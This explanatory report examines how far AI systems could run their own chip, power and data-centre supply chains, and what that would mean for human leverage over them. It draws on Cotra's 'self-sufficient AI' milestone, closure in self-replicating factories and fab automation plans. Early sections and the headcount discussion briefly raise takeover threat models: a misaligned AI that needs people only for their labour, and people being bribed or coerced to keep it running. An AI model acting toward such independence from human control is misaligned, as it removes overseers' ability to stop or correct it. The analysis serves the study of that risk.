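# AI that runs its own power, chip and infrastructure supply chains, and the loss of human leverage

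## What would it mean for AI to run its own supply chain?

An AI model is a very large file of numbers that does nothing until a computer runs it. The computers used for today's leading models fill warehouse-sized buildings, draw as much electricity as a town and wear out within years. The AI supply chain is everything that keeps AI running and growing: mines, chip plants, power stations, data centres, networks, and the machines that build and repair them. People do much of the work in it. If AI ran its own supply chain, machines directed by AI systems would do that work, and human workers would not be needed.

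No AI system runs its own supply chain today. The idea matters for economics because automated factories that build more automated factories could grow very fast. It also matters for control because people can now stop an AI system, at least in principle, by refusing to do the work it depends on. According to one risk argument, a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, has a reason to leave people alive only while it needs their work. According to another, called gradual disempowerment, people could lose their influence step by step as machines replace them, even without a hostile AI or an attack.

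### From quartz to a running model

*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) briefly lists the parts of the supply chain as quartz, silicon wafers, chips, buildings and power. Ajeya Cotra works on AI forecasting at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Looking at each step in more detail shows where people are involved.

Miners dig quartz, a common mineral that contains silicon, and furnace crews turn it into silicon and refine that to extreme purity. Other plants melt the silicon, draw it out as a single large crystal and saw the crystal into thin discs called wafers. Workers there load and tend the furnaces and check the wafers. The wafers go to a fab, a factory that makes chips on them. Its lithography machines project patterns onto each wafer with light, and other machines etch the patterns in and lay down new material, over and over. People in the fab set up, watch and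 fix these machines, which people at other companies build.

Workers at packaging plants then test the finished chips and mount them with memory, and assemblers put them into servers. Construction crews build a data centre for the servers, electricians and pipefitters connect its power and cooling, and technicians replace what fails. Operators run the power stations, and line crews repair the grid between the station and the building. Network links, which people also have to repair, carry users' requests in and answers out. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate how soon machines could take over all this work. Lee mentions the people who climb telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cable and squeeze through crawl spaces to connect it.

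It is hard to say where the chain ends. Clara Collier, who moderated that conversation, pointed out that somebody also has to mine the other ores and run the logistics, and said she found it very hard to separate the chips and energy that support AI from the rest of the economy. A fab needs chemicals, the chemical plant needs valves, and the valve maker needs steel and lorries. Anyone who claims that AI could supply itself has to account for these too, or explain how AI would do without them.

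### Self-sufficient AI

Cotra calls the end point self-sufficient AI, meaning a set of AI systems and their physical infrastructure that could maintain itself and keep making more copies of the AIs indefinitely if every human died tomorrow. A system that would stop when something broke would not qualify.

Cotra says that to reach this milestone, the AIs would first need robots to repair and eventually replace power plants, buildings and chips as they wore out. The AIs could run some extra copies of themselves on existing hardware by making their code more efficient, but those gains would run out, and further copies would require more mines, fabs and power. Over a longer period, they would also have to find substitutes for materials that ran short and cope with the heat and pollution from their own industry. Cotra does not think today's systems are close to doing this. She thinks AI will more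 likely than not reach the milestone within ten years, while Lee's median estimate is fifty years.

An AI system could have every skill the test demands and still fail it, because the definition requires deployment as well as capability. In Cotra's example, AIs are able to run robots that build and maintain power plants, but people still do that work themselves. If the people died, the AIs might not manage to build and place enough robots before the grid failed. The milestone therefore depends on decisions by companies and governments as well as on research, which Cotra counts as an advantage. A definition based on capability alone would hide real disagreements about whether firms would automate as soon as they could. She also expects a murky period in which robots do most of the work, people still do odd jobs throughout the chain, and no one can tell how replaceable those people are.

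Self-sufficiency in this sense is a late milestone, and much could change before AI reaches it. In the conversation with Lee, Cotra proposes weaker versions based on how many people an AI population needs to keep going, such as a million, 100,000, 10,000 or a thousand. Her guess for today is tens of millions, but she was also asking for somebody to map the whole chain and do the count. The number matters because a few thousand people are much easier to bribe, coerce or recruit than a few million. Lee doubts that it could fall to thousands while any human work remained, because the remaining jobs are scattered. If a mine in Chile occasionally needs a person, that person has to be in Chile.

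The number of workers a fab needs doesn't show how skilled they must be, and the skill required can change even if the number doesn't. A fab that needs 500 engineers with twenty years of experience depends on a small pool of people. If 500 people could instead do the physical work by following an AI system's instructions, with cameras on their heads and earpieces in their ears, the fab could hire nearly anyone. Cotra and Lee both expect this AI-directed human labour to become workable before robots can do everything, though Lee hopes that people would not put up with it.

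Cotra has since suggested measuring output instead of headcount. A later post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, asks how far production in a sector would fall if people left it. Farm output would still fall by 100%, even with tractors, because nothing would be planted. She uses "adequacy" for the stage at which output would fall by less than 100%, because the machines could keep producing something on their own. At "parity", removing the AIs would hurt output more than removing the people. At "supremacy", output would rise without people, as in chess, where a human partner now only slows the computer down. In the production of AI itself, adequacy is roughly the point at which barely self-sufficient AI begins. That point would be easy to miss, because no company would test for it by handing its operations to machines that could only just manage them.

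### Closure

Engineers considered a version of this problem when they asked whether a factory on the Moon could build another factory. NASA co-sponsored a summer study of the question in 1980. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, eds., 1982), the study's proceedings, presents a conceptual design for a 100-ton "seed" factory that would mine lunar soil and produce its own mass in new machinery every year. Whether the factory could copy itself depended on what the study team called closure.

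Closure is the share of its own parts, materials and energy that a production system can supply itself. One can check it by going through every item in the factory, down to the last screw, and asking whether the factory could have made it. The same test applies to matter, energy and information, where information means the ability to control the whole process without help. The factory must be able to make every kind of part it needs, in sufficient numbers and fast enough.

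Closing a gap usually means adding a machine, and the factory may not yet be able to make all of that machine's parts. Whether this ever ends depends on m, the average number of new parts that each part on the list brings with it. A list that starts with 1,000 parts grows to 1,000 × (1 + m + m² + …), which equals 1,000 / (1 − m) when m is below 1 and grows without limit when m is 1 or more. The finished list has 2,000 parts if m is 0.5 and 20,000 if m is 0.95. The team saw no reason in principle why the process would not converge, but it did not know how small a self-sufficient "machine economy" could be.

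Reaching full closure takes much more raw material than reaching 90%. The team calculated how much lunar soil a factory would have to process for each kilogram of new machinery, using three different mixes of chemical elements. In all three, 2 to 14 kilograms of soil were enough for more than 90% closure. Full closure took 45 kilograms for a factory that used only 18 elements, and 2,984 kilograms for a mix of 84 elements based on what American industry consumes. Freitas and Gilbreath therefore suggest that it may well be cheaper to stop at 90–95% and ship the rest from Earth as "vitamin parts".

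Now suppose that the 100-ton factory has 95% closure, and that it and all its descendants each make one copy a year. Every copy needs 5 tons from outside, so the total is 5 tons in the first year and 2,560 tons in the tenth, when 512 factories make 512 more. If the supplier stops shipping, growth stops completely, even though only 5% of each copy comes from outside, because a factory cannot run without its control electronics. A stockpile would delay this only briefly. Fifty tons covers ten copies, and a population that doubles every year would use that up during the fourth year. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) states the general rule that, with partial closure, the loss of a single vital input is enough to prevent replication.

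They also report that microchips top everyone's list of vitamin parts, the parts a self-copying factory would import rather than make. Making a few ounces of chips takes many tons of equipment, so a lunar factory does better to import the chips than to carry the plant that makes them. A self-sufficient AI couldn't do the same, because it runs on chips and would have to make its own.

Freitas and Merkle repeat an argument that the factories of the United States, taken together, already have full closure, since they can evidently make more factories. Leaving imports aside, this is persuasive for matter and energy. But people run those factories, so the argument shows that a large enough set of machines can produce all of its own parts when people operate it, and leaves open whether machines could do the people's work. For information closure, Freitas and Merkle point to computer viruses, which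 copy themselves without supervision. This is much weaker evidence, because a virus only copies a file and depends on computers that people keep running.

A manufacturer might also leave a gap on purpose. The 1980 team discussed selling a "mule", a factory that makes goods but lacks some element it needs to reproduce, and expected a black market in kits that supply the missing element. By withholding something the buyer needs, the manufacturer keeps some power over the buyer.

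### Power as the other side's dependence

The sociologist Richard Emerson worked out how much power such a position gives. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, defines the power of A over B as the amount of resistance on B's part that A could potentially overcome, and sets it equal to B's dependence on A:

Pab = Dba

B depends more on A the more B cares about the goals A helps it reach, and less the more easily B could reach them another way, taking into account the drawbacks of that alternative. Emerson specifies only whether each factor raises or lowers dependence, and leaves the exact function to be found case by case.

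His example is two children, A and B, who have only each other to play with. They take turns because each needs the other equally. Then a third child moves in nearby and makes friends with A but not with B. A now depends less on B and slowly gets to decide the games, even though B hasn't changed. Automation weakens a worker's bargaining position in the same way. An employer who can use a robot depends less on a technician, even if the technician is as skilled as ever.

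Human leverage is people's ability to change what an AI system or its owners do by withholding something the system or owners need. This is power in Emerson's sense. His theory applies directly to the owners, since its actors are persons and groups. Applying it to an AI system requires reading "goal" more loosely, as whatever outcome the system's behaviour tends to bring about. Emerson's own usage already includes rewards that nobody consciously seeks.

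Power in this sense can exist without being used, so a long period without strikes or shutdowns doesn't show whether people still have leverage. It also depends on who the parties are. The tens of millions of people in Cotra's guess have enormous power over AI companies if they act together, but almost none individually, because a company can replace any one of them. Emerson treats organising labour as the standard remedy, because a coalition removes the stronger side's alternatives. Each side also depends on the other. Freitas and Gilbreath note that many people take comfort in the thought that one can always pull the plug, then ask whether anyone could have unplugged all the computers of 1980. The more hospitals, banks and grids rely on AI, the more people harm themselves by withholding what it needs.

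### Owning, operating and being needed

People can control an input such as electricity in three ways. They can own it, which gives them the legal right to decide who gets it. They can operate the equipment that supplies it. Or they can be needed for it, so that the supply fails if they stop working. In a power station with a human crew, there is little reason to distinguish the three, because the owner gives orders to the operators and the station cannot run without those operators.

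Automation separates owning the supply chain, operating it and being needed to run it. It leaves ownership alone, and may even strengthen it, since there is no crew to refuse the owner's orders. But those orders now go to a control system, and they work only if the system obeys or if courts and police are ready to enforce them. Operation passes to machines by default, though people can keep some of it. A guard with the key to a breaker can cut off a data centre even if the power station would run well without the guard. People stop being needed once a machine can do their job at a tolerable cost, and no property right or key can change that. Until then, they can still be needed after losing both ownership and control. The workers with earpieces own nothing and decide nothing, but the plant stops if they all stop working.

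Cotra's test is whether the AIs would carry on if all the people were gone, so it measures only whether people are needed. An AI population could pass it even if people still owned every power station and could open every breaker. It could also fail if an AI system gave all the orders but relied on several million people to carry them out.

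## How much human work does it still take to make AI chips?

Chip plants already run with few people on the production floor, partly because people shed dust and skin that ruin chips, but the companies that own the plants still employ tens of thousands of people each. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the leading AI chips to its customers' designs, has more than 90,000 employees, according to TaiwanPlus' *TSMC Average Pay Reaches US$136,000 a Year*, which draws on TSMC's 2025 sustainability report. The chip division of South Korea's Samsung Electronics has about 70,000, according to Dong-Ilbo's *스스로 판단하는 ‘AI 팩토리’… 반도체 설계속도 20배 빨라져* (2026).

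Neither figure shows how many workers an AI chip needs, because both include researchers, managers and people who make chips for phones and cars, and both leave out suppliers. ASML, the Dutch company that builds the most advanced lithography machines, has 5,100 suppliers, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. Cotra's guess of tens of millions of people for the whole AI supply chain is more than a hundred times the combined staff of TSMC and Samsung's chip division, so if she is roughly right, most of the people AI depends on work elsewhere. Fab workers still matter for human leverage if the machines would stop without them, which depends on the jobs they do.

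### Following a chip through the factory

To design an AI chip, engineers at a company such as Nvidia write code that describes what the chip should do, and software works out where to put its billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing. The engineers then spend much of their time looking for mistakes, because a mistake that reaches the factory can delay the chip by months.

Software also prepares the masks, which are stencils that carry the pattern for each layer of the chip. Light blurs very small shapes, so the software distorts them on the mask to make them come out right on the wafer. This step, called optical proximity correction, takes an enormous amount of computing. Dong-A Ilbo reports that Samsung has used AI to make it about 20 times faster. The newspaper's headline is about the speed of chip design, but the figure covers only this step. People still decide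 what the chip should do and whether the design is ready to build.

Wafer production is fairly automated too. The furnaces that grow the silicon crystals control their own temperature, and machines saw and polish the discs. People replace worn furnace parts and work out why a crystal has failed.

Inside a modern fab, vehicles on ceiling rails carry wafers between machines in sealed boxes, and software decides where each box goes next. A wafer goes through hundreds of steps without anyone having to touch it. But according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung, SK hynix, and Micron form unlikely alliance to standardize robot charging*, even modern fabs need workers to move materials between floors and unpack products, and in older fabs workers still push wafer containers around on carts.

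For the finest layers, the lithography machine uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. It makes this light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin tens of thousands of times a second. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine works in a vacuum and steers the light with mirrors. Once it is running, it loads, aligns and exposes wafers by itself. But it arrives in pieces, and ASML's engineers have to do a lot of skilled work to assemble and align them. They also come back to service the machine. People still have to carry out the repairs, but ASML says in its annual report that its support engineers now use AI to diagnose machines in the field, which can make maintenance more efficient.

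The etching machines, and the deposition machines that add new layers, often use a plasma, a gas whose atoms have lost some of their electrons. Each step has a recipe that sets the gases, pressure, temperature and power, and the machine can follow it without help. But the plasma also wears away parts inside the machine and leaves residue on the walls, so the same recipe gradually gives different results. Process engineers study the measurements, work out what has changed and adjust the recipe. Technicians open the machine, clean it and replace the worn parts.

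Samsung is trying to automate some of the tuning. Shilov's *Samsung plans to eliminate humans from its chip fabs by 2030* describes small sensors that measure how evenly the plasma acts across a wafer. The system can already manage this one property automatically, and Samsung eventually wants equipment to optimise its own performance. That would take over some of the process engineer's job, but it wouldn't replace worn parts, and it would add sensors that can also fail.

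Testing takes few workers. Fine needles touch the contacts of each chip on the wafer while a computer records which chips work. When too many fail, engineers investigate, and they may have to trace the fault back through hundreds of production steps. Other machines cut up the wafer and mount each AI processor beside high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips so that data can reach the processor faster. This last stage, called packaging, traditionally took a lot of labour, and it is where Samsung has gone furthest in removing people.

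### Maintenance and installation

The robots on the ceiling rails do the same simple job all day, and engineers designed the building around them. Maintenance work varies much more. A technician may have to reach into a cramped machine, loosen a stuck part, notice an unusual stain and decide whether it matters.

Chipmakers try to do most of this work before anything breaks, by replacing, cleaning and inspecting parts on a schedule, which they call preventive maintenance. SEMI, the trade association for chip equipment and materials companies, and other industry bodies published a white paper on automating it in March 2026. *반도체 업계 "자동화 8년 걸린다…공정 로봇 도입, PM 표준화부터 이뤄져야*, an article in the Korean business daily 아시아경제, summarises the findings. Chipmakers still rely heavily on manual work and workers' experience, and many records are handwritten. Procedures and data formats differ between the firms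 that build the machines, the firms that run them and the contractors who help.

Fab machines vary so much in layout that it is hard to decide how much weight a robot should be able to lift, how much room it will have, or from which side it should approach. The industry has no common test for whether such a robot is safe. Most fabs pack and move spare parts by hand, so a robot that could install a part might still need a person to bring it.

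In July and August 2025, the industry bodies surveyed 79 people at companies including Intel, Samsung and SK hynix, a large Korean memory maker, about when the industry would automate preventive maintenance. About half expected it to take ten years, and the average answer was 8.23 years, which points to late 2033. That average is less precise than it looks because it comes from 79 guesses, and the people who know these machines best may be slow to imagine new ways of servicing them. But the respondents work for the companies that would have to do the automating, and their average is more than three years later than the date Samsung has set for its factories.

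Installation is similar work, and self-sufficient AI would need it to grow. Korea JoongAng Daily's *P5, M17, Y2* describes the stages of a new fab. Builders finish the shell and its supporting systems, then prepare the clean room. Crews bring in the equipment, connect it to power and gas, tune it and run trials. This can take years. SK hynix plans to open the first clean room of its Y2 plant in June 2029, and mass production can begin only after the later stages. An AI that could run every existing fab would still need people or robots to do all this before it could make more chips than those fabs allow.

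Chipmakers continue to depend on ASML long after it delivers a machine. Maintenance and upgrades of equipment already in customers' fabs brought in €8.2 billion in 2025, a quarter of the company's revenue, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*. Some of that money pays for improvements such as faster exposure, so the figure is only a rough measure of how much upkeep the machines need.

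### Who controls the chokepoints

A chokepoint is a step in the supply chain with so few suppliers that the rest of the chain stops if they withhold their product. EUV lithography is the clearest case, because only ASML sells the machines, as Tom's Hardware notes. ASML depends on another chokepoint, the German company Carl Zeiss SMT, which supplies all of its lenses, mirrors and other optical parts, according to longform.social, a blog that examined ASML's annual report.

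Foundries make chips to other companies' designs, and TSMC dominates the most advanced end of that business. A customer who lost access to TSMC could turn to Samsung or Intel, but switching would take a long time because engineers have to adapt a design to each foundry's process and the foundry then has to tune its machines for it. Samsung and Intel also couldn't quickly replace TSMC's output.

HBM comes from three companies, Samsung, SK hynix and the American company Micron. It consists of stacked DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, and the same three companies control almost the whole DRAM market, according to Tom's Hardware. Several of the new Korean plants, including Samsung's P5 and SK hynix's M15X, are for HBM or the DRAM that goes into it.

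Specialised materials are smaller but more numerous chokepoints. Japanese companies make most of the world's photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that records the pattern on the wafer. The two largest wafer makers, Shin-Etsu and Sumco, are also Japanese. The food company Ajinomoto supplies nearly all of the insulating film inside high-end chip packages. These products are cheap compared with an EUV machine, but a fab can't easily substitute similar ones because its whole process is tuned to the exact materials it uses.

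The company's owners and managers have primary control of a chokepoint, and governments can also use it, for instance through export controls. Workers share that control only while the company needs them.

A chokepoint can also take effect at different speeds. If ASML stopped selling machines, fabs would keep making chips with the ones they already had, and only expansion would suffer. If it stopped servicing them, output would fall as machines broke down and customers ran out of parts. A company that wanted to run AI without outside help would therefore need to copy ASML's service organisation as well as its machines, along with much of what those 5,100 suppliers do. As with the lunar factory, a company that could make 95% of the parts for an EUV machine but not the mirrors still couldn't build a working one.

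### Why fabs are hard to copy

Reproducing a leading fab takes more than money and blueprints, because much of what its staff know is tacit knowledge, practical know-how that they have not written down. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, argues in a blog post that much of the knowledge behind advanced chips is held by engineers, who pass it on through apprenticeship and experience. Other organisations have found this expertise hard to copy. The handwritten maintenance records in the white paper are consistent with this, but they also suggest that some of the knowledge is just badly organised and would be quite easy to collect.

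The number of steps makes small bits of know-how valuable. Suppose that a chip goes through 500 steps and that each step succeeds 99.9% of the time. If the failures are independent, the share of good chips at the end is

0.999^500 ≈ 61%.

If each step succeeds 99.99% of the time, about 95% of chips survive the whole process. A newcomer with the same machines who does slightly worse at every step could lose a third of the chips and have no single large mistake to fix. Real defects don't follow this pattern exactly, but the arithmetic shows why a fab can appear to be set up correctly and still lose money.

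When Intel moves a process from one fab to another, it follows a policy called Copy Exactly, reproducing equipment, settings and procedures as closely as it can, including details that seem unimportant. This makes sense if the engineers know that the process works but don't know for sure which details matter. It also shows that a company can transfer a process it doesn't fully understand, as long as it has the original to copy and experienced people at both fabs.

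For now, experienced fab engineers have a strong position in Emerson's terms, because their employers have few alternatives to them. Focus Taiwan reported that TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, speaking about Taiwan's low birth rate in June 2026, said he worried there would not be enough engineers and technicians in the future. His worry suggests that he doesn't expect fabs to stop needing people soon.

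Tacit knowledge can be written down, however, and the companies are trying to do so. ETNews' *삼성전자, 소부장 협력사와 데이터 공유 생태계 만든다* (2026) describes a Samsung platform that lets more than 60 companies, mostly equipment makers, see some of the process data that Samsung previously withheld for security reasons. Samsung and its suppliers analyse the data together and feed it into AI models that look for defects. When a machine fails, a supplier can now often diagnose it remotely instead of having to send a technician, according to Clubic, a French technology site.

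Something similar has happened at the shipyard of Samsung Heavy Industries, a sister company. Park Jeong-seo, an executive there, told Dong-A Ilbo that the biggest change from AI was that skilled workers' know-how was building up as data and becoming a company asset. Fab engineers' knowledge may be harder to capture, since tuning a plasma is different from welding a ship. But if it is as easy to capture, they will lose bargaining power before any robot can do the physical part of their work. An AI system could then tell a less experienced technician which part to remove and what to look for, which is the AI-directed human labour that Cotra and Lee expect.

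### The plans for unmanned fabs

Samsung's 2030 target goes back to August 2022, when it had recently set up a task force to make its key plants unmanned "by as soon as 2030", according to KED Global's *Samsung Elec. plans unmanned factories on manpower shortage* (2022). A Samsung official attributed the plan to Korea's falling population. Industry sources said an unmanned factory would still need a minimum staff to manage it.

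Samsung's largest reported gains from automation are in packaging. Tsai and Lin's *Samsung automating semiconductor packaging, doubling efficiency* cites a 2023 speech in which the head of Samsung's packaging business said that the converted lines had 85% fewer production staff and 90% fewer equipment failures, and that their equipment was roughly twice as efficient. Conveyor belts, lifts and wafer-transfer machines handled transport on these lines. Clubic repeated nearly the same figures in June 2026, so its report is not evidence of progress since 2023.

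They are also weaker evidence about wafer fabs than they seem. The converted lines made up about 20% of Samsung's packaging lines in 2023. Their operators moved to a control centre to manage the equipment and check for faults, so the total number of people needed fell by less than 85%. Most of the gain came from automating transport, which the leading wafer fabs had already done, so wafer fabs have far less of this easy work left to remove.

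The goal of a Samsung fab with no people by 2030 comes from press reports, including ETNews's article on the data platform. Samsung (2026) itself announced in February that it would turn all its manufacturing into "AI-Driven Factories" by 2030, with AI agents for quality control, production and logistics, and with humanoid and specialised robots on its lines. The announcement covers phones and appliances as well as chips, and Samsung did not promise in it to remove all the workers.

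Samsung set up a team to develop robots for its wafer fabs on 1 September 2026, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung forms team dedicated to developing robots for chip plants*. The team is likely to target maintenance first, which would affect both contractors and Samsung's own engineers. It is still defining routes, work areas and rules for storing parts, because procedures differ between machines and Samsung has to standardise them before a robot can follow them. 이 (2026), in *[단독] 삼성 “반도체 공장 무인화”… 로봇팀 꾸렸다*, reports on a robotics team in the same part of the company, which may be the same team under another name. Samsung plans to choose outside partners by the end of 2026, test their technology in 2027 and put robots into fabs from 2028.

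That would leave two years to get from the first robots to fabs without people, but the companies' own staff expect automating maintenance alone to take until about 2033. Samsung could well have many robots at work by 2030, but it is much less likely to have removed the need for technicians by then, unless the robots improve far faster than the industry expects.

Lam Research, an American maker of etching and deposition machines, launched a fab maintenance robot called Dextro in 2024. Industry officials told Korea JoongAng Daily that Samsung might build something similar. Dextro does the repetitive work of installing, fastening and cleaning parts that wear out, and Lam calls it a collaborative robot, meaning one that works alongside people. It can tighten every bolt to the same force, and probably does that job better than a technician, but a person still has to work out what is wrong when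 a machine behaves oddly.

Samsung's rivals have made less specific plans. SK hynix also aims for an autonomous fab by 2030, according to Tom's Hardware. Clubic says TSMC and Intel do too but cites no statement from either company, so there is no good reason to treat 2030 as their target. Dong-A Ilbo reports that TSMC is adopting digital twins, which simulate a whole factory so that engineers can test changes before making them. These help a company run its fab better but don't by themselves remove any workers from it.

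*Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron forge rare alliance* (Chen, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the three memory makers were working together on charging standards for mobile robots in fabs. A fab that buys robots from several manufacturers may need a separate charging station for each model, and floor space in a clean room is expensive. Common batteries, connectors and software would solve this, and the fab's scheduling system could later decide when each robot should recharge. The talks are at working level, with no approved specification or schedule, according to *Working-Level Staff at Samsung, SK hynix and Micron Discuss Shared Fab Robot* (EconoTimes, 2026). Companies first explored common standards for fab robots about ten years ago, without success. The new attempt suggests that they expect to buy robots in large numbers, but they are still some way from running a fab without people if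 they have yet to agree on how to charge the robots.

A fab's headcount doesn't measure how much output it would lose without its workers. Clubic reports that during a strike in spring 2026, production fell by only 18% on Samsung's memory lines but by more than half on its foundry lines. A strike ends long before most machines wear out, so a longer absence could reduce output further.

### How long the existing chips would last

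If chip production stopped, AI would keep running on the chips already in data centres. AI Impacts puts the lifetime of a GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI models, at about five to seven years. Taken literally, that estimate means every GPU in use today would be out of service within seven years.

But a lifetime can mean two things. Companies often retire a working chip because a newer one does more with the same electricity. If no newer chips were coming, that reason would disappear and owners would run old chips until they broke. Chips also don't all break at the same age. If a fixed share of the working chips failed each year, with no repairs and no replacements, the stock would shrink like this:

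| Share of working chips that fail each year | Still working after 5 years | Still working after 10 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 77% | 60% |
| 10% | 59% | 35% |
| 15% | 44% | 20% |

These rates are illustrative. The last row corresponds to an average life of about six years, the middle of the AI Impacts range, and even then a fifth of the chips would still work after ten years. If better code let each copy of an AI run on a fifth of the computing power, those chips could run as many copies as before. In real data centres, the failure rate would probably rise as the chips aged. Unrepaired failures in memory, power supplies and cooling would also take working chips out of service.

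So withholding new chips would quickly stop AI from growing but would shut down existing AI only slowly. A self-sufficient AI could run on its existing chips for several years while it got chip production going without people. It would have much less time to take over maintenance of the fabs, because their plasma chambers need cleaning and new parts long before the chips wear out.

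## Who keeps the power, data centres and networks running?

A power cut would stop AI much sooner than a halt in chip production. Most data centres could run only until their backup generators ran out of diesel, typically in one to three days. The chips also need cooling, spare parts and a network connection. Computers already handle most of the routine operation of power grids, data centres and networks, but people still do nearly all of the construction and repair. AI therefore depends here mostly on line crews, electricians, technicians and sailors, and on only a few workers in control rooms.

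### Balancing supply and demand

A grid's wires store almost no energy, so power stations have to produce electricity at the same rate that customers use it. Operators can tell whether they do from the frequency of the current, which should be 60 hertz in North America and 50 in most other places. When supply falls short, the missing energy comes out of the heavy spinning parts of the generators. They slow down, and the frequency drops at an initial rate of

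rate = f × ΔP / (2H)

Here f is the normal frequency, ΔP is the missing power as a share of the running generators' capacity, and H is how many seconds the spinning parts could supply full output from their stored energy. Suppose a 60-hertz grid with an H of 4 seconds loses 2% of its supply. The frequency falls by 60 × 0.02 / 8 = 0.15 hertz per second. In the eastern United States, automatic switches start cutting off customers at about 59.5 hertz, which this grid would reach in just over three seconds if nothing else responded.

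No person could work out what had happened and fix it in three seconds, so engineers automated this response long ago. Controllers on the generators open the fuel or steam valves as soon as the frequency drops, and batteries respond even faster. Every few seconds, a central computer signals power stations to adjust their output slightly to bring the frequency back to normal. In the large American electricity markets, other software calculates every five minutes how much each station should produce to meet demand cheaply without overloading a line.

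Control-room operators make the slower decisions. They decide whether a line can go out of service for maintenance, what to do when the weather forecast is wrong, and which areas lose power if there isn't enough for everyone. They also try to keep the grid able to lose any one line or generator without collapsing. Software checks thousands of these possible failures, and the operators choose what to do about the dangerous ones.

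Data centres have made power grids harder to run. In July 2024, a fault on a transmission line in northern Virginia caused about 60 data centres to switch to backup power at almost the same moment, cutting demand on the grid by 1,500 megawatts. The voltage rose, and operators had to bring it back down by switching off equipment that had been supporting it. Many of the data centres stayed on backup power until staff reconnected them by hand.

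Grid companies mostly use AI to forecast and advise. Britain's system operator uses machine learning on satellite images to predict solar output over the next few hours. In 2025, California's operator began a trial of software that reads reports of equipment outages, which engineers otherwise have to read themselves. RTE, the French transmission company, has run competitions since 2019 in which AI systems operate a simulated grid, rerouting power when lines fail. Running a real grid is much harder, because sensors fail and a rare mistake can black out a country. Still, control-room work consists of reading screens and giving orders, so it is probably easier to automate than any other human job in the power system.

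Restarting a grid after a blackout can take physical work as well as planning. Spain and Portugal lost power within seconds on 28 April 2025, and Spain didn't finish restoring its transmission grid until early the next morning. Operators first need a station that can start without outside power, often a hydroelectric dam. They use it to energise a line, start another station, and reconnect customers in small blocks so that supply and demand stay equal. An AI system could plan the order of these steps, but if a switch jams or a station won't start, somebody has to go there.

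### Repairing lines and building solar farms

Power line repair is hard to automate because every job is different. A crew may have to drive up a muddy track, cut away a fallen tree and replace a broken pole. The control room disconnects the wire before anyone touches it. The crew then checks that it is dead and connects it to the ground in case somebody switches it on by mistake. Utilities use drones to find damage, and some crews use remote-controlled arms to hold live wires, but people still do most of the repair work.

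Power stations need less day-to-day attention. A gas turbine can run for weeks while technicians change filters, check oil and replace faulty sensors. They occasionally inspect the blades with a camera on a flexible tube, and every few years specialists take the turbine apart to replace worn parts. Solar farms have no fuel supply and few moving parts, so they would suit an AI population with few workers, though their panels and electronics eventually fail too.

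Robots have done more to help build solar farms than any other kind of power plant. A large solar farm stands on thousands of steel posts, called piles, which a crew has to drive into the ground in exactly the right places. The American company Built Robotics sells an excavator, the RPD 35, that does this on its own. It carries nearly 200 piles in baskets, finds each position, drives the pile and checks the result. The company estimates that one machine with a two-person crew can install 300 piles a day, compared with about 100 for a conventional team (pv magazine, 2023).

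Meta is using these machines at a solar project for Hyperion, its largest data centre, in Louisiana. *Meta's Largest Data Center Project Is Bringing in 72-Ton Robots* (Ticong, 2026) reports ten machines and a rate of nearly 1,000 piles a day. If that is the combined rate, each machine installs about 100 a day, which is a third of the company's 2023 estimate and no more than a conventional team installs. The robots could still save labour, because they need only small crews.

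Other builders are adopting them too. Blattner, a large American builder of renewable power plants, agreed in September 2025 to use dozens of Built Robotics machines over three years. The robots will assist Blattner's crews with surveying, drilling, trenching, moving materials and driving piles, according to the two companies' announcement, *Blattner and Built Robotics Announce Contract to Improve Safety in Solar Construction* (RoboticsTomorrow, 2025).

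Robots can also do much of the work that follows pile driving. Charge Robotics, an American start-up, brings a portable factory to the site, where robots assemble tracks, brackets and solar panels into 40-foot sections. A robotic vehicle then carries each 800-pound section to its place. One of the founders told MIT News that the system automates all the mechanical installation except pile driving, which Built Robotics has automated. A builder could therefore use robots for most of the heavy work on flat, open ground. Electricians would still have to connect the panels to the grid, and other crews would have to build the substation.

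### Power plants at data centres

On-site generation means producing power at the data centre itself. The industry also calls it behind-the-meter power, because the electricity doesn't pass through the utility's meter. Uptime Institute's *Regulations for behind-the-meter power are emerging* (2026) describes systems that supply data centres through private lines instead of the public grid. Companies build them mainly to save time. In *Bypassing the Grid*, Michael Thomas, who runs the power and data-centre project tracker Cleanview, says that a new data centre in the busiest part of Virginia can wait up to seven years for a grid connection. He estimates that an AI data centre can bring in $10–12 million a year per megawatt, so its owner will accept inefficient generators if they arrive early.

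Far more of these plants are planned than operating. Thomas counted 59 American data centres in mid-2026 that planned to generate their own power, about 90 gigawatts (GW) in total, but only four had plants in operation, with a combined capacity of about 2 GW. Elon Musk's xAI had three-quarters of that capacity at its Colossus sites near Memphis. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) gives worldwide figures from the research company BloombergNEF. Martos, in *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double*, counts American gas plants for Global Energy Monitor, a non-profit that tracks energy projects.

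| Count | Area | Planned or further along | Under construction | Operating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bloomberg Government, March 2026 | World | 114 GW | 7.5 GW | 2 GW |
| Thomas, mid-2026 | United States | about 90 GW | 1.1 GW | 2 GW |
| Martos, August 2026 | United States | 189 GW | 16.9 GW | not included |

The counts of plants under construction probably differ so much because the researchers define the start of construction differently. Thomas uses satellite images and finds sites where the data centre is going up but the generators haven't arrived. The totals for planned plants are an even weaker guide to what companies will build. In Axios' *A stunning U.S. gas build-out is coming — maybe* (2026), Martos said it was "nearly impossible" to tell which proposals had a real chance. By November, BloombergNEF's worldwide total had risen to 181 GW, but EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181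 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers* (2026) stresses that this is not a forecast.

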